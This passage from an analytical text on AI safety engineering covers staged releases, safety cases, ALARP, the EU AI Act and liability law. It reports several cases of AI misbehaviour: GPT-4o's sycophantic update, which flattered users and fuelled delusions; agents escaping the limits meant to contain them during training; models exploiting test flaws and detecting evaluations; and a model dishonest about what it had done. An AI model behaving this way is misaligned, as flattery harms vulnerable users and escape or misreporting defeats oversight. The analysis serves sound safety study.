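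Some harms are so rare that only wide use will reveal them. Suppose a new version feeds a dangerous delusion in one user out of 10,000. A test on 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. The company would need to test about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and a single case would look like bad luck. Among 500 million users, there would be about 50,000 cases, and the pattern would be hard to miss. No workshop could supply that evidence, but by then those 50,000 people would already have been harmed.

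A company can get most of the evidence with less harm by widening the release in stages, as van de Poel recommends for experiments on society. With 1% of the users it would expect 500 cases, which is enough to see a pattern, but only if someone is measuring the right thing.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's staff were measuring the wrong thing in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", in the company's words.

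OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, so an FMEA team that examined the changes one at a time would have passed them too.

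Staff at the company had discussed the hazard of flattery for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems. But the launch process had no test for it. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, the A/B test showed that users liked it, and managers launched it.

That result was almost inevitable, because people tend to enjoy flattery and a test of what people enjoy will count it as an improvement. The company's main evidence from real use was therefore misleading, as the recovered money may have been for the Dutch tax authority.

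The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own data that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than the nine months at Uber and the five years in the Netherlands, but it was too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice over the weekend, for example by quitting a job because ChatGPT called their business idea brilliant. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality.

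OpenAI concluded that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. This is generally true, but it is an odd lesson to draw here, because people inside the company had sensed the fault before launch. The company acknowledged that it should have paid more attention to them. It promised to test for sycophancy, try some models on volunteers first, announce even small updates, and treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics are good.

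Simon Willison, a software developer, found the company's first explanation thin but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down (Willison, 2025). *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* was more critical, pointing out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the update made this much worse. If so, the rollback returned users to a milder form of the same problem. By July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was comparing the company's statements with its actions, after a newspaper article by Kashmir Hill about people sent "spiraling" by conversations with the chatbot.

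Later events made the hazard look larger and harder to remove. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. In October it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then claimed. The lesson reached other developers to some extent, and they began looking for the problem before they knew how to prevent it. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic's researchers looked for sycophancy among other faults and found some in nearly every model they tested, from both companies.

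How quickly harms are corrected therefore has to be weighed against how quickly AI spreads. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, by a former member of TikTok's safety staff, argues that AI adoption takes months rather than decades, which leaves no time to repeat social media's long learning curve. ChatGPT's four-day recovery is some evidence that companies can still correct faults in time when they can undo them centrally. It isn't evidence that they can do so for faults that build up unnoticed over years, or for models that anyone can download and keep.

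### What computing has not learned from disasters

In all three cases, somebody had known about the problem. Uber's drivers had met pedestrians outside crosswalks, Palmen had written her memo, and OpenAI's testers had felt that something was wrong. Kroll and colleagues think this is typical. They argue that people had known about the hazards but had not acted, for social, political and economic reasons that they group into six "unlearned lessons". They reject the view that disasters are usually freak accidents.

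| Lesson | A past disaster | The same pattern in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | *Challenger*: what engineers knew about safe temperatures did not govern the launch | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX: the company offered a subsystem's record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence for a different aircraft | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
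| Permanent rush | USS *Scorpion*: the US Navy cut safety work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner | Developers talk of a race, and test versions become infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank: after a stress test exposed a weakness, staff changed the model's assumptions | Findings about harm go through lawyers and press officers |
| Safe parts, unsafe system | Chernobyl: parts that worked as designers had imagined combined disastrously | Companies rely on filters added to a model |
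| Kick the can | Air France 447: the pilots took the blame for a failure between them and the automation | Companies put a "human in the loop" and hold that person responsible |

The bank's case is a clear example of a hazard analysis that identified a real risk but didn't prevent the harm. Its risk staff tested what would happen if interest rates rose and found that its bonds were vulnerable. Because this result threatened the growth that managers wanted, the risk department changed the assumptions until the model produced a more favorable result. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

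The claim that people knew beforehand needs some care, because investigators can usually find someone who warned of a disaster, and nobody looks for warnings about disasters that never happened. Kroll and colleagues chose famous disasters, so their examples can't show how often organisations ignore a known hazard and nothing happens. They also write, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that designers would probably have redesigned a system if they had foreseen its failure. Both claims can be true if the people who know about a hazard often can't change the design. That describes Uber and the Dutch tax authority well, but OpenAI less well, because its managers had heard the testers' doubts and chose to rely on the numbers instead.

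If organisations often already know about hazards, better methods for finding them will help less than advocates of those methods hope. Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations give critics a formal role in development, questioning safety claims and tracing plausible ways to fail. They warn that appointing an official dissenter achieves little on its own. Experiments with devil's advocates on teams have found limited effects when the dissent isn't sincere or when colleagues treat it as a formality. Critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. The organisation also has to agree in advance that certain concerns will be decisive, because otherwise it will argue each one afresh under pressure, as happened when engineers warned against launching *Challenger* in the cold and were overruled.

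OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' judgement is a rule of this kind. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company keeps it, because a launch that testers stopped leaves no public trace. Kroll and colleagues would probably say that a rule isn't enough, since they caution against treating a safety culture as an operating system that managers can install.

### Closing the loop

Engineers use investigators' findings in later designs by adding a loss scenario to the next STPA, a line to a checklist or a new test. Uber's engineers changed their software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and OpenAI's staff added tests for sycophancy. Inside one company, this can take months or less. It is harder to get a finding to other companies before they have the same accident.

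The AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm for years, mostly from published sources. Einarsson and colleagues propose sorting such reports by who was harmed (an individual, a group or society as a whole), then working out which kinds of system tend to cause which harms. A company planning a talking bear could look up earlier talking toys and find Hello Barbie's privacy problems and Kumma's advice about matches. Einarsson and colleagues think such records are especially useful for individual harms, which are often easy to repair but very difficult to discover in advance. Bias in training data is easier to spot before release if someone who knows the subject inspects the data.

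CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses the same database to examine how harm occurs. It distinguishes three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) from three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which comes from putting a system into a particular setting). These categories are useful prompts for a hazard analyst, but a real case can span several. In the Dutch scandal, officials chose nationality as an input, the people checking the scores failed to protect families, and the program fed into a ruinous repayment rule. Filing the case under one category would leave out most of what a designer could learn from it.

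CSET also says the surge in reported incidents may be a sign that current efforts to prevent harm are falling short. That may be right, but the count would also rise if more people used AI or journalists took more interest in it. Aviation authorities can measure safety by dividing accidents by flights. There is no similar rate for hiring programs because nobody knows how many decisions they made worldwide last year, so nobody can say whether they are becoming safer.

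The bigger shortage is of information about causes. The NTSB could reconstruct Herzberg's death to a fiftieth of a second because it had the car's data, the operator's phone records and the right to question Uber's staff. A newspaper reporting a wrongful refusal of benefits usually has to rely on the family's account and a press office's statement. From an entry that reads "chatbot flatters users", another developer learns only to worry about flattery. A CAST-style entry would add that the company had begun rewarding answers users liked, that its trial measured only whether users liked the result, and that testers with doubts could not stop the launch. The maker of a companion app could check its own process against those three facts in an afternoon.

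Databases built from published reports also miss the harms that the people who publish overlook. For most of the time that the student-grant algorithm was in use, there were no published reports of its harms to enter. Audits could fill some of these gaps if auditors reported causes as well as error rates. Laws are beginning to require companies to report serious incidents, which should help with the worst harms.

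Good reports don't guarantee learning. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a European guide for industries with a long history of reporting, lists symptoms that help organisations recognise when they are failing to learn, and traces them to deeper faults in an organisation's culture. Those industries have trained investigators and regulators who read the reports. Most companies that put a chatbot into a product have neither, and nobody requires them to consult an incident database before launch.

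A candid account of a failure also carries the same legal risk as a written list of hazards. OpenAI's account of its failed update is among the most informative that an AI company has published, and extending the safety board's legal protection to AI investigations would encourage more like it. But families who sue an airline can still use the facts that investigators uncovered, while a bereaved family suing an AI company may have little evidence beyond what the company chose to publish.

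## What must be shown before release, and what the law requires

In some industries, a company must explain in writing why it believes a system is safe before running it. Britain extended this rule to offshore oil after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, recommended that every operator write this explanation, called a safety case. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and some researchers want them to cover unfairness and deception as well as injury.

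### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer breaks a claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning for why someone who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim.

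For the sepsis tool, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe as a prompt for doctors on one named ward. The writer could argue that the design controls each hazard the team found. For stale data, the smaller claim would be that the tool never shows an estimate when its readings are more than ten minutes old, perhaps supported by a test in which engineers cut the data feed 200 times. A doctor who doubts the conclusion can point to the step she rejects. She might accept the 200 tests but object that the engineers always cut the feed completely, while on her ward it usually just slows down.

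Many engineers draw these arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces the notation to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. The evidence in a safety case gives reasons to believe the claim, not a mathematical proof of it, and later evidence can defeat those reasons.

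Any gap in the hazard analysis is also a gap in the safety case, since nobody argues that the design controls a hazard they haven't thought of. A safety case also holds only for its stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes one as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way". If the hospital moved the sepsis tool to a ward with fewer nurses, the tool would need a new case, even if its code stayed the same.

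### As low as reasonably practicable

Someone also has to decide how safe is safe enough. British law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which engineers usually express as a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the duty to a 1974 Act and its meaning to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed.

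One of the judges weighed the risk against the sacrifice, meaning the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Suppose a machine guard costs £300,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that employers should subtract any savings from the sacrifice. If the guard also cuts repair bills by £100,000, the sacrifice is only £200,000.

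Nobody has fixed how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. When the company was deciding whether to check its housing program for a fault, and people could repair half the harm, an even comparison favoured the check only if the chance of a fault was above 10%. If gross disproportion meant five to one, ALARP would require the check at any chance above 2%.

This works only if people can judge where a risk falls on the scale. HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, but these cover workplace accidents, where nobody disputes that a crushed hand is an injury. In cases of unfair treatment, people often disagree first about what happened.

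### A claim about unfair treatment

Suppose a company sells a city a program that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency, and a tenants' group fears that disabled people will lose out. In its safety case, the company claims that the program does not treat disabled applicants in this city unfairly. It defines unfair treatment as overlooking people in urgent need more often when they are disabled. The company argues that four smaller claims together support the main one.

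| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The definition captures the unfairness that matters | Minutes of two meetings with the tenants' group | Whether applicants outside the group agree |
| The program overlooks urgent cases about equally often in both groups | In a test on 4,000 past applications, it overlooked 12 of 80 urgent cases among disabled applicants (15%) and 43 of 360 among the rest (12%) | Whether the gap is real, and whether the city had recognised the urgent cases |
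| Staff use the ranking in the same way for everyone | Training records | What staff do on a busy afternoon |
| If the program becomes unfair, someone will notice | A complaints procedure | Whether applicants can tell that the program ranked them too low |

The test is the only measurement here, and it included just 80 urgent cases among disabled applicants. The true rate at which the program overlooks such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 24%, so it may overlook disabled applicants about as often as other people or twice as often. Even if the true rates were 15% for disabled applicants and 12% for others, the company would need about 1,300 urgent cases among disabled applicants, sixteen times as many as it has, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

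More applications of the same kind wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that the company based its definition of "urgent" on officials' past decisions. If officials failed to recognise the need of a wheelchair user stuck on the fourth floor, the test labels her as not urgent and counts the program as correct when it ranks her low. The health-care model that used past costs to stand in for illness had much the same fault. Some disabled applicants will also never have told the city about their disability, so the test puts them in the wrong group.

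An honest writer of a safety case might be able to claim only that, judging by officials' past judgements, the program probably overlooks disabled applicants no more than about twice as often as others. Few people would accept that as fair. A good safety case is useful partly because it makes the company state such a weak claim openly, when it might otherwise say that it had tested the program for bias.

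The company could also add a safeguard, and ALARP helps decide whether it should. Suppose the city receives 12,000 applications a year, 1,200 of them from disabled people, and an official reads the 900 of these that the program ranks low. At 20 minutes each, this takes 300 hours and costs about €15,000. If the program overlooks 15% of urgent cases, the official could find up to 36 of them, at roughly €420 each. That cost would hardly be grossly disproportionate. The reading is worthwhile whether or not the program is biased, so the city doesn't have to settle that question first.

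For everyone else, the same calculation gives about €1,200 for each urgent case found, which is also hard to call grossly disproportionate. But a city that accepted both results would be reading most of its applications by hand, which might defeat the purpose of buying the program.

### Weighing benefits and risks across everyone affected

A safety case need not show that anyone benefits from a system, or that the people at risk are the ones who benefit. Porter and colleagues offer a template called PRAISE that covers both. Its main claim is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated context will be ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The definition includes "reasonably" because someone could object to any decision. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and the social contract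 tradition.

They build the argument on four principles from medical ethics:

- beneficence: the system should benefit the people it affects;
- non-maleficence: it should not do them unjustified harm;
- respect for human autonomy: it should respect their ability to live by their own reasons;
- justice: the balance of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy should be equitable.

Transparency supports the other four because nobody can check the argument without information about the system and the decisions people made in building it.

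The people writing the case start by filling in a table for each of the first three principles, listing who benefits and how much, who bears which remaining risks, and whose autonomy the system limits. For autonomy, they ask whether the system nudges or deceives people, whether people can consent or opt out, whether someone can physically stop it, and whether it responds to what people care about. Porter and colleagues use an imaginary robo-taxi service as their example. A lone passenger at night might not want the car to make a detour to pick up a drunk stag party, but a hazard analysis focused on collisions would miss this problem.

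They then compare the groups. Here are some of the entries from the robo-taxi example, with changes that the people affected might ask for.

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury; anxiety; loss of privacy | Privacy guarantees from the developer and the operator |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets; cleaner air | Injury, especially for people poorly represented in the training data; the cars' cameras | Public air-quality data, and a review of the service if the air gets worse |
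| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Retraining or other jobs |
| Developers and operators | Money | Legal and reputational damage | |

Under the justice principle, the developers first look for unacceptable combinations of risk, benefit and limits on autonomy, borrowing from Hansson's method of sorting people by role. No group may bear risk without any benefit. A group that bears risk for a small benefit must get more benefit or compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. If the developers can't remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that the system should not go into use. The developers then check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by making poorer residents travel further to find affordable transport.

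Finally, specialists and the people affected, or representatives they trust, discuss what remains. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and the technical, legal and financial facts, and propose changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues adapt this procedure, called reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls.

The template covers harms such as taxi drivers losing their jobs to the cars, which an excellent safety case could leave out because they aren't accidents. It would also reject the hypothetical program that searched every benefit claimant's records, unless the city gave honest claimants something in return for the intrusion.

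The drivers and the company may still not agree, because the drivers may reject any version of the service and the company may reject any compensation that would satisfy them. Someone would then have to decide whose objection is reasonable, which the template doesn't settle. Porter and colleagues worry that powerful parties could dominate the discussion, so they want the most vulnerable groups to be well represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep everyone working toward a result they could justify to all. They also ask how far the analysis should extend, for example to the people who mine the minerals or to future generations, but leave the question open. A company could make almost any system look equitable by choosing a narrow scope.

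They acknowledge that there are no agreed measures of non-physical harm or of limits on autonomy. Using their template would not make the claim about disabled applicants any better supported, but it would require the company to state what disabled applicants gain from the program. If the answer were "nothing", the gap in the evidence would matter more.

PRAISE has had a little practical use. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies it to Dora, an automated voice agent that calls patients after cataract surgery. The interim findings included unexpected risks to the autonomy of the clinicians who work with Dora, so the template led the researchers to consider people other than patients. *E-LENS* (2025) combines STPA with an ethics assurance case and begins from users' requirements. This is a sensible way to make the case specific, but it would probably miss the requirements of a taxi driver,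 who is not a user of the robo-taxi.

### Arguing for the conclusion you want

People who write safety cases usually want the system approved. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the consultants QinetiQ had recently worked on the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed key dangers and left open about 40% of the hazards it listed. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and said the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork.

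Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, whereas people doing a hazard analysis look for ways it could hurt someone. Doing the hazard analysis first should help, but it's no guarantee, since the Nimrod team had looked for hazards too.

Defenders of safety cases reply that someone independent should review them. In industries such as aviation, a regulator often does this and can refuse approval. But independent review can fail. In the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, which was supposed to be an independent adviser, had not done that job properly. A reviewer needs access to the evidence, time to look for what is missing, and the ability to reject the case without losing a customer.

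The other reply is to put doubts in the document itself, by adding a second argument about how much confidence the main one deserves. In the housing case, the writer might record that officials may have underestimated disabled applicants' needs, that nobody has reread the old files, and that a named manager decided to launch anyway. This makes the doubts harder to forget, and an investigator can later see who knew about them. But staff may soften their doubts or leave them out, because company lawyers warn engineers about this kind of record.

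### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

After its AI agents repeatedly got past the limits meant to contain them, OpenAI proposed on 29 September 2026 that companies write a safety case before training frontier models with reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to a serious safety alert within a set time, training would pause automatically.

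The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reported that the safety case would rest on several kinds of safeguard. Developers would review training data, penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tests, and monitor agents during training. They would also keep agents' records tamper-proof and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would have to stop work if that rate passed a set limit. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

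The proposal includes both replies to the Nimrod problem. Staff would record dissents in "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why, and several people would have a veto. But all the reviewers would work for the company that wants to train the model. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the plan as far better than current practice, but wanted to extend the veto to the board and members of the technical staff. He also worried about the company's reliance on lists, and doubted that these steps together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

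The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the release of models to employees or the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, said the company had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman were proposing that all companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would play. Altman and Brockman proposed setting the levels partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has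 published for its own models.

These plans mainly concern models that resist or escape control. They also cover some ethical hazards. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not always honest with users about what it had done. But a company could meet all the September conditions and still train a model that flatters lonely people.

### The EU AI Act before and after harm

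The European Union requires some of this by law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, combines precaution with correction after the fact, as five of its articles show.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Anyone who sells or uses AI | Avoid a list of banned practices | Before any harm |
| 9 | Makers of high-risk systems | Look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them | From design to the end of use |
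| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Assess how their use of a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights | Before first use |
| 72 | Makers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | After sale |
| 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | After harm |

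The bans in Article 5 already apply. They include social scoring, exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The last ban would rule out the hypothetical call centre's software however carefully its makers designed it, so legislators have settled a question that the team had to decide for itself in the worksheet. The alarm that wakes a tired lorry driver would still be legal, because the legislators did not treat fatigue as an emotion.

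The makers' duties in Article 9 closely resemble safety engineering. Makers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and then inform and train the people who will use the system. Engineers follow nearly the same order of preference. Makers must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, but legislators did not say what "acceptable" means, whereas the British courts did say what ALARP means.

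Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. The hiring program described earlier, which 100 employers use, shuts carers out of a whole trade. Its maker can test it for bias against carers but may fairly say that the design doesn't control how many employers buy it. A private employer doesn't have to do the Article 27 assessment. So everyone could obey the law without anyone being responsible for the harm.

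The city with the housing program would have to do that assessment. It would describe how it will use the program, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will supervise the program, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It would then notify the authorities but wouldn't need their approval. The makers of most high-risk systems also check their own compliance. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's effects on human rights without this law requiring it, and the assessment did not prevent the biased pilot.

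Under Article 73, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, as do death and serious harm to health. The maker could therefore have to report an unlawfully discriminatory ranking just as it would an injury. But the maker has to find out about it first, and the disabled applicant at the bottom of the list doesn't know that the program overlooked her.

The Act probably wouldn't cover some of the harmful systems in this history, such as the Dutch student-grant algorithm and Avola, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Discrimination caused by a bad rule may harm people just as much as discrimination caused by a bad model, but different duties apply.

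### What changed in 2026

The makers' duties for high-risk systems should have applied from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July that came into force on 27 July, postponed most of them. Part of the reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

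- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

The start date for the duty to assess fundamental rights moves too. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents concern the same high-risk systems, so in practice they are likely to matter only from these dates. Systems on sale before the relevant date need not comply unless their makers change the design significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without the risk management required of a competitor that launches a month later.

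Legislators also made it easier to look for discrimination. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias among the main changes. Amsterdam needed such data to test Smart Check, and the company in the housing case needs to know which applicants are disabled. Applicants can still decline to disclose a disability, but the change gives the company a clearer right to use the data it has.

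*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments to the EU's AI Act, notes that they rolled back no duty already in force and increased the number of banned practices from eight to ten. It therefore disputes the common summary that the EU "delayed" the Act. One new ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

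Fake sexual images were causing harm well before the ban. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew, some as young as 11. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread to millions of people on X. Around the start of 2026, X users got the platform's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and some of the resulting images showed children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendments, in November 2025, did not include the ban. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations that followed.

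Rismani and colleagues had treated such images as a known danger of image generators in 2023, and the harm was obvious from the purpose of a program that undresses people. Legislators acted after the harm had become public and widespread. The case for acting earlier was about as strong as such cases get, because few people would lose anything of value from the ban and the victims can't get the images back.

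### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability law applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying compensation can lead companies to look for hazards beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim compensation without proving carelessness if a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or certain damage to property or data.

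The directive also reduces the advantage a company gains by not looking for hazards. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes the product defective if the company refuses. It can make similar presumptions when a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove. A company can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although some countries may restrict this defence. The company's own ignorance is not enough. If a talking toy bear told a child where to find matches and she burned herself, its maker could hardly argue that the hazard was undiscoverable when consumer groups had already published it.

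Compensation has limits even for injury. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an American opinion piece published by Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, but that a company cannot do so after a catastrophe. It concludes that frontier AI needs licensing and independent testing before release. The argument also applies, to a lesser degree, to the Dutch families, who received money years after losing their homes.

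The directive provides no remedy for most ethical harms. Legislators stated that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability under it. The disabled applicant whom the housing program overlooked could claim only if the delay damaged her health. Otherwise she would have to rely mainly on national equality law, since the EU's law against disability discrimination covers jobs but not housing.

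The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that might have helped people in her position. In fault-based claims, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so later that year. The directive never became law, though some articles still describe it as in force.

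The AI Act will let people ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain its role in a decision that significantly affects them. The applicant could learn that the program ranked her low because her file recorded no urgent need. But she couldn't learn from her own file whether the program does this to disabled people more often than to others, which is what a court would want to know.
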